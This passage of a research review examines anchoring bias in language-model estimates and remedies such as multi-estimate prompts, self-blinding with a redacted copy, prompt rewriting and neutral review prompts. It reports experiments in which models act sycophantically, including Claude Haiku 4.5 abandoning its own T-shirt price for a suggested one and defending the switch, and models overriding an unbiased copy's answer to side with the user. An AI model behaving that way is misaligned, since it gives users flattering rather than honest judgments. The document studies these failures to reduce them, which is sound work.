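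The intervals are far too wide to conclude that several estimates help weak models and harm stronger ones. For both Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-120b, the change is compatible with anything from a huge reduction to a large increase.

The width arises because the main analysis had only one reply per question for each combination of anchor and format, and the anchors were close together. The high anchor was 2.25 times the low one, which is a small gap on questions the model can't answer accurately. If two replies differed by a factor of two purely by chance, the index for that question would be 0.85 or −0.85. If they differed by a factor of 1,000, as they might if one was in litres and the other in cubic metres, that question alone would move the average over 50 questions by 0.17, about the size of the whole increase in gpt-oss-120b.

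Asking for five estimates may also have prevented some wild answers without making the models less anchored. The interval for gpt-oss-120b's index ran from −0.92 to 0.97 with one estimate and from 0.03 to 0.42 with five, and the interval for Qwen3-8B's index narrowed by about half. More repetitions of each question would show whether asking for five estimates has this effect.

### Why most of the comparisons are descriptive

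If a model can recall the height of a mountain, seeing a random number first should not change its answer. A low index then reflects recall rather than resistance to anchors, and a remedy can't improve on it. Jhang therefore screened the models before the main experiment, using 20 estimates that each model gave without an anchor on a separate set of ten questions. GPT-6.1 Sol and both versions of Gemini 3.8 Flash could recall too many of the answers, so Jhang did not use their results on the anchoring questions to test hypotheses.

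Jhang kept Qwen3-8B as a benchmark, with no formal tests. Jhang also did not formally test the effect of the multi-estimate format on gpt-oss-120b, because simulations based on the trial questions showed that the main experiment would have too little power to do so. The remaining figures are descriptive. Jhang reports them with intervals but did not commit in advance to drawing a conclusion from them.

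That leaves Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the only model with a formal test of whether five estimates change the pull of an irrelevant anchor. Its anchoring index fell by 0.06, which was not significant (p = 0.33). The interval around that change includes reductions larger than 0.10, which Jhang had set as the smallest change that would matter, so the test doesn't rule out a meaningful effect. Sonnet was also a poor model for this test because its index started at 0.02, which left little anchoring to reduce.

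The results for informative anchors are more consistent, and they count against asking for several estimates. When the prompt attributed the same numbers to a reliable reference source, the index was higher with five estimates than with one in all six cases. The increase ranged from 0.02 in Gemini 3.8 Flash at low effort to 0.97 in Qwen3-8B, and three of the six intervals excluded zero. These comparisons are also descriptive, and the agreement across all six cases is weaker evidence because the models answered the same questions. The index may rise because a model that gives five estimates can include both its own and the source's instead of having to choose between them.

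### The request matters more than the arithmetic

The five estimates in a reply are not independent, because the model has the earlier ones in its context when it writes each later one. They were also close together on Jhang's anchoring questions. Their typical spread around the average was about 10% in Qwen3-8B and between 4% and 15% in the other models, while the anchors were 50% above and 33% below the truth. If all five estimates have shifted toward an anchor and differ by only a few per cent, averaging them can't undo the shift.

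Any real reduction in Qwen3-8B therefore probably came from the request for five estimates, which may have changed what the model considered before it gave a number. A preregistered follow-up supports this, although it used probability problems without anchors and a different set of four models. Asking for weights along with the estimates raised the average error on Bayesian problems (updating a probability in light of new evidence) by 2.75 percentage points. Weighting those estimates instead of averaging them equally changed the error by only 0.05 points.

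The follow-up also compared the formats on accuracy. On the Bayesian problems, the average error was 5.1 points with one direct estimate, 10.5 points with five weighted estimates, and 0.8 points with a prompt that asked the models to work through the arithmetic. On a second task, which presented the same facts in positive or negative wording, five weighted estimates reduced the error from 7.9 to 2.1 points, but most of that improvement came from one model, Google's Gemma 4.

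Jhang also tried changing the answer scale. In a pilot with four problems per condition, GPT-4o-mini gave five estimates after an irrelevant high or low anchor. The gap between the high-anchor and low-anchor estimates was 3.3 points on a scale from 0 to 100 but only 0.9 points on a scale from 0 to 13. However, a larger follow-up without anchors suggests that smaller scales may not be useful. On scales from 0 to 13 or 0 to 15, models repeated percentages from the problem about 1% of the time, down from 31%, but their average error rose by nearly 7 points.

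### Reasons against the anchor

Psychologists have had more success asking people for reasons than for more numbers. In a procedure that Mussweiler and Strack (2000) call "consider the opposite" in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, a person lists reasons why the anchor might be wrong before giving an estimate. This follows from their selective accessibility account, since looking for arguments against the anchor should bring to mind the knowledge that the comparison left out.

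In their main experiment, an experimenter took a ten-year-old Opel Kadett to car dealerships and repair shops and asked 60 mechanics and dealers what it was worth. He told some that he had thought of about 2,800 marks, and others about 5,000. He asked half of the experts for reasons against his figure before they gave their own. The experts could inspect the car, and most had more than ten years of experience. The anchor still influenced them, but it had less effect on those who had given reasons against it.

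Politeness is another possible explanation. A mechanic may not want to tell a customer that his car is worth far less than he thinks, and a direct request for counterarguments gives the mechanic permission to do so. Mussweiler and Strack therefore planned to check whether people who produced more arguments also showed less anchoring, a pattern that politeness would not easily explain. A test on a chatbot would have the same ambiguity, since developers train chatbots to be agreeable. A prompt that invites disagreement may change the model's answer without changing its underlying estimate.

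Mussweiler and Strack describe an earlier experiment by Chapman and Johnson in which people compared the chance of a Republican winning the next presidential election with the last two digits of their social security number, then estimated that chance. Anchoring appeared in people who gave no reason or a reason that agreed with the anchor, but disappeared in people who gave a reason against it. A general request for more thought would have mixed people with agreeing reasons and people with opposing ones.

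None of the three averaging procedures reproduces the human procedure. An opposing anchor gives the model a number in the other direction, but no reason to doubt the first anchor. A multi-estimate prompt asks for alternatives but doesn't ask the model to question the anchor, and in Jhang's experiment the five estimates stayed close together. A prompt closer to the human procedure would name the anchor, ask for specific facts that count against it, and then ask for an estimate.

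### Averaging one person's guesses

Multi-estimate prompts have a different human counterpart, the "crowd within". Vul and Pashler tested it in a study that Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014) set out to replicate in *Measuring the crowd within again*. In the original study, people answered eight general-knowledge questions and then, unexpectedly, had to make a second, different guess at each. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than a single guess. The benefit was larger for people who made the second guess three weeks later, when they presumably remembered less of the first. A model that writes five estimates in one reply is at the opposite extreme, because all the earlier estimates are still in its context.

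*Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd* starts from Herzog and Hertwig's method for making a person's second guess differ more from the first without a wait between them. People estimated the year of a historical event. They then had to assume that their estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, and make a new one. The average of the two was closer to the truth than the first estimate. The method combines averaging with "consider the opposite", though people argue against their own first answer rather than an anchor. Researchers still disagree about how robust the benefits of averaging one person's estimates are.

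In another version, people make their second estimate from someone else's point of view. In *On an effective and efficient method for exploiting the wisdom*, averaging the two estimates made 93 of 150 participants more accurate in one experiment and 24 of 28 in another. But it was no better than averaging the estimates of two different people.

These gains depend on the guesses differing. Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected*, asked people to estimate how many asterisks, between 50 and 100, had appeared on a screen. At first, averaging a person's own responses helped. After 12 practice trials with feedback, people became much more accurate but gave nearly the same answer each time, so averaging their own responses no longer helped, although averaging across different people still did.

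GPT-4 behaved like the trained participants on most of Lou and Sun's questions, and averaging runs that repeat the same number doesn't improve the estimate. Making a model produce varied estimates isn't enough either. Douven points out that spread among estimates doesn't mean their errors are weakly correlated; for example, five estimates can range widely and all be too high.

Human studies suggest asking several different models instead, which may well improve accuracy but is less likely to remove anchoring. If every model sees the same high anchor and moves toward it, the pooled answer will too. The crowd-within experiments don't settle this, since they tested whether averaging improved people's accuracy, not whether it reduced anchoring.

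### Choosing the opposing anchor

Averaging estimates from separate runs requires anchors on both sides of the baseline, which are hard to choose when the baseline is unknown. An experimenter could find the baseline by running the model without an anchor and then place the anchors symmetrically around it, but would then no longer need the average.

Without a baseline, the experimenter can still check the anchors using the comparison format. If the model answers "higher" for the low anchor and "lower" for the high one, the anchors probably lie on opposite sides of its unanchored answer. If it answers "higher" for both, the experimenter needs a higher anchor. Each comparison should take place in a new conversation so that the rejected anchors don't influence the final answer.

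The answers can also show whether the two anchors surround the baseline. If an anchor pulls an answer only part of the way, the answer lies between the anchor and the baseline. An answer below the low anchor then means that the baseline is lower still, so both anchors are above it.

With equal pulls, the two answers can even recover the baseline from badly placed anchors. The anchoring index then equals the pull, $k$, and rearranging the earlier equation gives

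$$B = \frac{y_L - kL}{1 - k}$$

For the lake, the index is 0.40 and the formula gives (200 − 40) / 0.60, or about 267. That is closer to the baseline of 240 than the plain average of 280, but still too high because the high anchor shifted the answer more than the low one did. The method also becomes unreliable when anchoring is strong. At an index of 0.9, an error of 5 in both answers would produce an error of 50 in the estimated baseline. The method follows from the algebra but is untested, and researchers would need to try it on real models before relying on it.

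Outside information can also help set the anchors. Mussweiler and Strack did not know what the car experts would say without an anchor, so they asked an independent expert for a fair buying price and a fair selling price, 4,500 and 3,300 marks, and set the anchors 500 marks outside that range. For a model, the range could come from a reference work or a different model. This works only if the range contains the model's own baseline, which it may not if that baseline is badly wrong.

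A very distant anchor is almost sure to lie on the correct side, but it can still shift estimates, at least in people. In an experiment that Mussweiler and Strack cite, an anchor of 140 years raised estimates of Gandhi's age. They report that the strength of anchoring doesn't depend on how extreme the anchor is. If the shift were the same size at any distance, any two anchors on opposite sides would cancel, however far away each was. If the shift grows with distance, as the formula above assumes, one distant anchor would pull the average toward itself. Experimenters could find out which is true of a given model by keeping one anchor fixed and moving the other.

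Averaging over opposing anchors has a further problem when the original anchor is informative. If an expert has predicted 76, the opposing prediction for a separate run would have to be invented, and averaging the two answers would dilute real evidence with fabricated evidence. A genuine second forecast would add information, but there is no reason to expect it to fall on the other side of the baseline.

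### What averaging costs

A both-anchors prompt needs one call to the model, while a separate-run average needs at least two, or more if the answers vary from run to run. A multi-estimate prompt needs one call with a longer reply. Jhang cautions that the length of the output doesn't establish a fivefold saving from requesting five estimates in one call instead of asking five times. Five estimates from one call also provide less information than five independent ones, so comparing the two methods on price alone would be misleading even if the price were known.

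Anyone who can replace an anchor with an opposing one can usually delete it instead. The model then gives its baseline answer in one call, whereas averaging separate runs takes two and requires guessing where the baseline lies so that the anchors fall on either side of it. Averaging over opposing anchors makes sense mainly when the number has to stay, for example because a form requires a previous value or because the number is in a document that the model needs for other reasons.

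## Withholding the number instead of asking the model to ignore it

Deleting an anchor and telling a model to ignore it are both meant to produce the baseline answer. If the anchor is deleted, the model has nothing to correct for. A model told to ignore the anchor has still read it, so it has to correct for the anchor's effect by the right amount. For the invented lake, it would have to subtract 120 from its answer after the high anchor, but the prompt doesn't include that figure. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* found that an ignore instruction did not reliably remove the shift.

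In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tested whether models can make this kind of correction, and whether letting them consult a copy of themselves that hasn't seen the biasing information helps. Their tasks concerned race, gender and sycophancy (siding with the user). There seems to be no published test of the method on numerical anchors, so applying the results to them is an inference.

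### How far an instruction lands from the blind answer

The race and gender task had 65 scenarios, each with a yes/no decision about a person, such as whether to award them a scholarship. Christian and Mazor wrote eight versions of each scenario, combining two genders with four races, and a ninth that mentioned neither and used "they". The answer to the ninth version is the *blinded answer*, which corresponds to the baseline answer in an anchoring experiment. They tested GPT-4.1 and a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

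They measured answers in logits, the logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no". A difference of 3.85 logits multiplies the odds by about 47, which would turn a 50% chance of "yes" into 98%. The table shows the average distance between each model's answer and its blinded answer.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
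| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| What would you have decided if you didn't know? | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Redacted scenario added to the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blinded ones, and the direct request to simulate not knowing moved them furthest. The instructions reduced some differences between groups, but both models still favoured Black people under all three. Some corrections also overshot. In the scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favoured men by 0.67 logits with no instruction and women by 1.95 when it was asked what it would have decided without knowing.

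The last row is the most relevant to redaction. Christian and Mazor asked the model to rewrite the scenario without race or gender, inserted a correct rewrite as if the model had written it, and told the model to consider only that text. Race and gender no longer had a significant effect, but the model's answers were much further from the blinded ones than when it had no instruction. As with the warning that Kapetanovic and colleagues tested, the model treated every version alike but didn't give the answer it would have given blind.

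Logits can make the failure look bigger than it is. A 9-logit move from 5 to 14 only raises the chance of "yes" from 99.3% to almost 100%. Some of the move may also come from the extra wording. Still, the request to simulate not knowing made "yes" much more likely, particularly in scenarios where the blinded answer was "no", so the errors weren't limited to cases where the answer was already nearly certain.

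Christian and Mazor expect the problem to persist in larger models, because the model being simulated grows along with the one doing the simulating. They don't show this experimentally, and neither of their models is recent. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) provides some support from experiments in which models were told to forecast past events as if they didn't know the outcomes. The models kept an advantage on events from before their knowledge cutoff, even with chain-of-thought prompting, in reasoning models, or when their written reasoning appeared to follow the instruction.

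### Consulting a blinded copy

Christian and Mazor's alternative, *self-blinding*, works as follows:

1. The model receives the full scenario, usually with an instruction such as "ignore race and gender".
2. It has a tool that sends a prompt to a new copy of the same model, which can't see the conversation.
3. It writes a version of the scenario without the biasing details and sends it to the copy.
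4. The copy answers the question.
5. The original model reads the copy's answer and gives the final one.

Models often skipped the tool. With the "ignore" instruction, Qwen used it 30% of the time and GPT-4.1 24%. With "do not discriminate", they almost never used it. The redactions were also imperfect. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender to the copy after an "ignore" instruction, but it left gendered pronouns in a third of its calls, and Qwen left them in 78%. Sometimes a model sent the scenario without the question, as if the copy could read the earlier conversation.

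Christian and Mazor therefore tested the final step separately, using correct redactions they wrote themselves. Both models overwhelmingly adopted the copy's answer. Their answers were closer to the blinded ones than with no remedy, and no longer significantly favoured any group. This is good evidence that models will use a blind answer when they have one, but it doesn't show that they can produce the redaction that answer depends on.

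Models overrode the blinded copy more often in the sycophancy task, which used 60 disputes, such as roommates arguing about cleaning. Every prompt included both sides, and only the order and the labels "my side" and "their side" changed. The labels moved Qwen's support for a position by an average of 16.1 logits and GPT-4.1's by 9.3. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it favour the other party by 5.9 logits. For the blinded copy, Christian and Mazor replaced the labels with random letters, such as "Person D" and "Person Q".

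GPT-4.1 followed its blinded copy 79% of the time, so it overrode about one answer in five. It followed 83% of the copy's answers that favoured the user and 76% of those that didn't. Christian and Mazor's figures for Qwen are inconsistent, because the overall rate they report (85%) is lower than both the rate for answers that favoured the user (94%) and the rate for those that didn't (89%). Qwen's override rate could therefore be from about 6% to 15%.

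Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes "knowingly sycophantic". A simpler possible explanation is that the original model still has the "my side" label in its context when it reads the copy's answer, and the label keeps pushing its answer towards the user. Either way, a model that has seen the biasing information can bring some of the bias back at the last step.

### Redacting an anchor from an estimation prompt

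If a numerical anchor is correctly redacted, the blinded copy gives the baseline answer, which any anchoring experiment with a no-anchor condition has already measured. It remains unknown how well models remove anchors from prompts, and how they use a blind estimate after seeing the anchor. In a yes/no task, the model can only accept or reject the copy's answer, but with numbers it could compromise, for example by answering 300 when its anchored answer was 360 and the copy's was 240. Someone who only wants the baseline answer can use the copy's estimate without passing it back to the model.

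Suppose the prompt about the lake contains a useful fact as well as an irrelevant anchor. The table shows three attempts to redact it.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Our ticket machine printed the number 500. A survey of one tenth of the lake found 24 islands. Does the whole lake have more or fewer than 500? How many does it have? |
| Too little removed | A survey of one tenth of the lake found 24 islands. Does the whole lake have more or fewer than 500? How many does it have? |
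| Too much removed | A survey of part of the lake found some islands. How many does the whole lake have? |
| Correct | A survey of one tenth of the lake found 24 islands. How many does the whole lake have? |

The first attempt deletes the mention of the ticket machine but keeps the comparison, which is probably the stronger anchor. The second removes every number as a possible anchor, including the survey result, which implies about 240 islands. The correct version keeps that result and removes both mentions of 500.

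If you blank out the 2,500 in the fjord question that Huang and colleagues used, the model's earlier reply of "Higher" or "Lower" is still in its context and hints at the size of the missing number. It's safer to start a new conversation that contains only the redacted prompt.

A simple way to check a redaction is to write the original prompt once with an anchor of 100 and once with 500, then redact both. If the two redacted texts are identical, the copy's answer can't depend on which anchor was used. A model may word the two redactions differently even when neither contains the anchor. The experimenter can then run both many times and compare the average answers. Someone also needs to read the redacted texts, because even identical ones can have lost useful facts.

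### Earlier methods that rewrite the prompt

Researchers had models clean up prompts before anyone tested self-blinding. In *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (Weston and Sukhbaatar, 2023), a model first rewrites the prompt to keep only the relevant or unbiased parts, then answers the rewritten prompt without seeing the original. Weston and Sukhbaatar tested this on Llama 2 70B, which is now long out of date.

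One test used 200 trivia prompts in which the user also gave an opinion, such as "I think the answer is Johnny Depp but I'm really not sure."

| What the model saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original prompt with the opinion | 62.8% |
| Original prompt, plus an instruction to answer in an unbiased way | 71.7% |
| Original prompt and the rewrite together | 74.5% |
| Rewrite only | 80.3% |
| Question with no opinion | 82.0% |

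This is probably the clearest comparison between ignoring information and not seeing it. The instruction closed almost half of the gap between the first and last rows, and the rewrite alone closed about nine-tenths. Much of that gain disappeared when the original text stayed in the prompt. Similarly, in Christian and Mazor's experiment, a redacted scenario in the same conversation did not restore blinded answers. An experimenter who redacts an anchor should therefore discard the original prompt.

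Another test added an irrelevant sentence to maths problems. In one, the model had to work out that Mary had 25 pieces of candy, but the problem also said that Max had 1,000 more books than Mary, and the model answered 328. When the added sentences were on the same topic as the problem, rewriting the problems raised accuracy from 51.7% to 61.3%, while telling the model to ignore irrelevant sentences didn't consistently help. The model got the candy problem wrong because it used the irrelevant number in a calculation. An anchor shifts an estimate without being part of the calculation, so rewriting might work better or worse on anchors.

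Echterhoff, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Bias in Decision-Making with LLMs*, tested a similar method called self-help, in which a model rewrites a prompt so that "a reviewer would not be biased by cognitive bias". It greatly reduced the effect of question wording on college admission decisions. GPT-4 admitted 37.5% of applicants when asked whether to admit them and 78% when asked whether to reject them. With the rewritten prompts, the rates were 27% and 28%.

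Echterhoff and colleagues also report results for "anchoring", by which they mean the influence of a model's earlier decisions about other applicants. Rewriting the prompt couldn't remove those decisions, so the researchers showed the model all of them and asked it to change any that might be biased. The two Llama 2 models changed 40% and 52% of their decisions, which suggests they were being inconsistent more than correcting a bias. This procedure is closer to self-reflection than to withholding, and it provides little evidence about numerical anchors.

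Self-help had mixed results in a later comparison. *Cognitive Debiasing Large Language Models for Decision-Making* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested it against a longer method that checks a prompt sentence by sentence, names the type of bias, rewrites the affected sentences and repeats the process. On a monetary policy task, self-help raised GPT-4o's average accuracy from 61.5% to 92.5%, close to the longer method's 95%. But self-help lowered Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy from 83.5% to 81.2%, while the longer method raised it to 89.2%.

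The biases in that study did not include anchoring. The added sentences also always favoured the wrong answer, for example by claiming that most people had chosen it, so deleting them could only help. A real prompt, however, may contain a number that improves the estimate.

### Where withholding fails

Some tasks depend on the number, such as judging whether a builder's quote is too high. The model can still estimate the cost without seeing the quote, and ordinary software can then compare the two. This doesn't work if the quote has to count as evidence about the cost in the final judgment, because the model then has to see it.

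A model that redacts an anchor has to read it first. The leftover pronouns in Christian and Mazor's experiment show that traces can survive after the explicit information is removed. For the lake, a model that had seen 500 might write that the survey found "many islands", and one that had seen 100 might write "a few". Nobody has measured whether this happens with numerical anchors. Software can avoid the risk by applying a fixed rule when the anchor has its own field, as it did in the grading prompts of Kapetanovic and colleagues, because no model then has to read the score. They call leaving out irrelevant metadata the direct safeguard. The benefit could be large, since adding the revision details and a low prior score lowered by 22 percentage points the share of texts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed.

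Redaction can also remove useful evidence. In Weston and Sukhbaatar's trivia test, prompts that included a correct opinion from the user led to more correct answers than the question alone, and rewriting those prompts removed the advantage. The redactor also has to decide whether a number is evidence, which may depend entirely on a label, such as "random-number generator" or "reliable reference source" in Jhang's experiment.

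Even removing the number completely only restores the model's baseline answer, which may be poor. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, GPT-5.4 reported 7.3 errors too many on average when the prompt gave no count. When the prompt overstated the count by two, the model repeated that number every time, so it was off by only two. However, its score for how well the reported errors matched the real ones fell from 0.20 to 0.17. The study recommends leaving the count out of the prompt, which is right for a test of proofreading, although someone who needed only the total would have got a more accurate answer with the misleading number.

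This problem is likely to be worst for quantities the model has no information about. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) measured anchoring in gpt-oss-120b and found a median index of zero on general-knowledge questions, where withholding the anchor would change little. On invented quantities the index was between 0.90 and 1.01, so the model practically copied the anchor. Withholding it there would remove nearly all of the shift but leave the model with almost nothing to base an estimate on.

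## Asking the model "Are you sure?" after a suggested price

A number can also enter a conversation after the model has given its own estimate. The user already has the baseline answer by then, and probably asks "Are you sure?" hoping for a more careful one. Cohen and Hage-Youssef, in *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (July 2026), tested the effect of asking that question together with a suggested price.

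### The T-shirt experiment

Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini were each asked to act as a pricing strategist and set a launch price for a premium cotton T-shirt. The brief gave a unit cost of $12, a target margin of at least 50–60%, and competitors' prices, including $40–95 for "premium basics", the shirt's category. Without a suggested price, the average over 1,000 runs was $63.71 for Claude and $56.97 for GPT-5.4 Mini.

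The suggested prices ran from $10, which is below cost, to $1,000. Most of the others were about 20% or 55% above or below the model's own median price. The prompt attributed each price to one of seven sources, such as an intern, the user's manager, the consulting firm McKinsey or "a previous analysis". All of these suggestions are informative anchors, though an intern's guess is weak evidence.

In one design, the opening prompt included a sentence with the suggested price, and each combination of price and source had 300 runs. In the other, the model first gave its own price, and the user replied, "Are you sure that this is the right selling price? In fact," followed by the same sentence. If the model didn't adopt the suggested price, the user repeated the challenge up to four more times. Most combinations had about 1,000 of these conversations. The study produced more than 350,000 recommendations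 in total.

Claude usually adopted the suggested price at once. It answered exactly $52 in 23% of runs when the opening prompt suggested that price, and in 99.6% when the suggestion came with the challenge. For $100, the bottom of the luxury range, the share rose from almost zero to 64%. In one conversation, Claude first recommended $48 as a competitive price for premium basics. When told that an intern had suggested $160, it switched to that price and argued that the shirt belonged with luxury basics. Claude switched to $160 in 13% of conversations after one challenge and in 83% by the fifth, although the later messages contained no new information.

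Claude never accepted $1,000, and it accepted $10 in 13% of conversations, even after five challenges. The brief may explain why it resisted $10 much more than $160. A 60% margin on a shirt with a unit cost of $12 requires a price of only $30, so the cost figures rule out $10 but not $160. The argument against $160 depends on the shirt's market position, which Claude could simply describe differently.

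GPT-5.4 Mini adopted suggested prices less readily. After the user asked "Are you sure?" once, it adopted a suggestion of $70 in 32% of conversations and one of $90 in fewer than 1%. It almost never adopted $10, $160 or $1,000, however many times the user asked.

### The timing effect runs in opposite directions

Cohen and Hage-Youssef conclude that for both models, a challenge moves the price substantially more than the same suggestion made at the start. Their average prices support this for Claude but contradict it for GPT-5.4 Mini. They don't report an anchoring index, but their averages over the seven sources give these values:

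| Suggested prices compared | Claude, suggestion at the start | Claude, after one challenge | GPT-5.4 Mini, suggestion at the start | GPT-5.4 Mini, after one challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 20% below and above the median | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| About 55% below and above the median | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| $10 and $160 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

Asking for the model's own price before suggesting one made Claude far more anchored and GPT-5.4 Mini far less anchored. The study misses the second result because it compares the two designs mainly by how often a model gave exactly the suggested price. When the opening prompt suggested $70, GPT-5.4 Mini gave exactly $70 in 7% of runs but came within $2 in 85%. When challenged after giving its own price, it gave exactly $70 more often (32%), but its price in the remaining conversations averaged about $56, close to its baseline.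 Perhaps its earlier price acted as a competing anchor, though nobody has tested this.

An intern's suggestion is equally good evidence whether the model sees it before or after answering. The model must therefore be giving it the wrong weight in at least one of the two cases, whatever the right price for the shirt is.

All these conversations are about a single T-shirt, and both models are small and have since been surpassed by their developers' newer ones. The researchers also tried Google's Gemini 3 Flash but dropped it because its answers were unreliable and it barely responded to the suggestions, so the results for the two remaining models may exaggerate how common the effect is.

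### Rechecking, anchoring again and social pressure

Asking "Are you sure?" can change a model's answer in three ways. The model may recheck the evidence and find a mistake. If the message repeats the suggested price, that price may anchor the model again. The question may also signal that the user is dissatisfied, and a model trained to please people may change its answer for that reason alone.

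In the pricing study, Claude's average price was $34 after a challenge that suggested $30 and $91 after one that suggested $100. Rechecking the brief can't be the main cause of this shift, because the brief was the same whatever price was suggested. The study can't separate the effect of the anchor from that of social pressure, because every challenge both questioned the answer and suggested a price.

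There are two weak clues. When the suggestion was $1,000, the first challenge left Claude's average at exactly $63.71 for all seven sources, so being questioned was not enough to change it, though the absurd suggestion may have made the question easy to dismiss. When the suggestion was $100, Claude adopted it in 90% of conversations if it came from "a previous analysis", but in only 50% if it came from the user's manager. If Claude had mainly been deferring to authority, the manager should have had more influence.

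A better experiment would compare four follow-up messages, all sent after the model has given its own price. The study used only the last.

| Follow-up message | Invites a recheck | Supplies a price | Signals doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral request to review the answer | Yes | No | No |
| "Are you sure?" alone | Yes | No | Yes |
| Neutral request that mentions the suggestion | Yes | Yes | No |
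| "Are you sure?" with the suggestion | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, ran a similar comparison on 200 trivia questions with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. A challenge with no alternative ("I think that's wrong") made the model abandon 71 correct answers and fix 12 wrong ones. When the user politely stated a wrong answer without criticising the model's, the model abandoned 77 correct answers and fixed one. Pressure alone made the answers unstable, and a specific alternative shifted them toward that alternative even without pressure.

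Tran also used school maths problems with numerical answers. After one request to answer again, 174 answers were still wrong. Stating the correct number fixed 44% of these, and "Try again" fixed 10%.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) used eleven challenges that offered no alternative answer, ranging from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately." The more aggressive ones made the model agree with the user more often.

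Other models also differ in how they respond to the timing of an objection. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) compared objections made before and after a model answered, using objections that named a specific answer. In three of five tests, models followed the user more often when the objection came afterwards, by 14 to 33 percentage points. Qwen3-4B did the opposite on multiple-choice questions, by 20 points. Naming an answer made models follow the user more often in all five tests.

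On this evidence, the suggested price probably caused most of the effect in the pricing study, and the challenge probably made Claude more willing to give up its own price. Only the missing follow-up messages could confirm this.

### Can a model correct itself without new information?

The evidence is mixed on whether simply asking a model to review its answer improves it, and the result depends heavily on whether the model has something to check. Removing the price and the pressure from the request may therefore not be enough to make reflection useful.

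Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, review their own answers without outside feedback. On logic problems where a model can test each condition in turn, Claude's success rate rose from 76% to 94%. Averaged over the five models, review raised scores by 12.7 points on time arithmetic and 6.1 on multistep arithmetic, but lowered them by 4.3 on film recommendations.

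Claude did worst in Codenames, a word game with many reasonable clues and no single right one. It replaced its clue in 98.7% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Setting a price is more like choosing a clue than checking a logic problem, so Claude's general readiness to replace its answers may have contributed to its behaviour in the pricing study. That readiness can't be the whole explanation, because Claude kept its price when the suggestion was $1,000.

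Models can also correct numerical answers that come from a calculation. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, asked three older models to verify their wrong answers to school maths problems. GPT-3.5 fixed 27% of its errors, Claude 3 Haiku 29%, and a DeepSeek model 17% (5 of 30). Li tested only wrong answers, so the experiment can't show how many right answers the same request would have made wrong.

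In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) tested how Qwen3-4B responded when the user followed each multiple-choice answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" With replies limited to 96 tokens, accuracy fell by a statistically insignificant 1.3 points. With up to 1,024 tokens, it rose by 5.7 points, because the model fixed 43% of its wrong answers and abandoned only 14% of its right ones. Even a mildly hostile question can prompt a model to recheck its answer if it has enough tokens to do so.

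Lee also gives a simple rule for when a review pays off. If a model fixes a share $c$ of its wrong answers and abandons a share $k$ of its right ones, the review raises accuracy only when

$$\text{accuracy before the review} < \frac{c}{c + k}$$

For Qwen3-4B, the threshold was 0.43 / (0.43 + 0.14), or about 76%, and its accuracy before the review was 66%. A model with the same two rates that started at 90% accuracy would lose about 8 points.

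Tran's results look less encouraging, since a plain request to answer again fixed none of the wrong trivia answers. But the request included instructions to reply briefly and not to change the answer unless the model was sure it had been wrong. Trivia also depends on recall, so the model had little to recalculate.

More reasoning doesn't always make a model's answers more stable, either. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) reports that on subjective tasks, chain-of-thought prompting tended to make models change more of their answers after a challenge.

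These gains probably carry over poorly to anchored estimates. The model can correct a wrong sum by finding and fixing the faulty step, but an anchored price need not contain a mistake. Suppose the model answers $72 when it would have answered $64 without a suggestion, and both prices fit the brief. A reviewer can then approve every step of the argument for $72 without correcting the shift.

### What a neutral review prompt looks like

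A neutral prompt has to leave out both the suggested price and any hint that the answer is wrong. It should use the same words whatever the model answered, because a user who asks for a review only after a surprising price is giving the model information. It should also make keeping the answer as acceptable as changing it, point to the evidence, and leave room for the reasoning. For the T-shirt, it could read:

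> Work out the launch price again from the product brief, using the unit cost, target margin, competitors' prices and customer acquisition cost. Keep your earlier price if the brief supports it, and change it if it does not. Explain your reasoning, then give one price.

Stav and colleagues similarly told the reviewing model not to assume that the answer is correct or wrong. The rest of their procedure is less neutral. In the same prompt, they tell the model to be a "strict, skeptical" critic. In the next, they ask for "a new, correct solution", but say to keep the original logic if the critique found no errors.

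Neutral wording removes only the social pressure. If the suggested price was in the opening prompt, the model still has it in context when it reviews its answer. Lou and Sun tested their reflection prompt under this condition, with the predictions in the opening prompt. The model's first answer is also in context, and if the suggestion shifted that answer, the review starts from an anchored number.

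### Reviews that could still help

The most promising reviewer is a fresh copy of the model that receives the brief without the suggested price, like the blinded copies Christian and Mazor used. If the model gave a price before it saw the suggestion, the user doesn't need a copy, because that first price is free of the anchor. The user can keep it and weigh the suggestion separately.

A fresh copy of the model gives only its baseline answer, which may be wrong. Tran took 81 trivia questions that the model had still answered wrongly after being asked once to answer again, and asked them in a new chat. The model got none of them right. It always chose its most probable wording, so it was likely to repeat its first answer.

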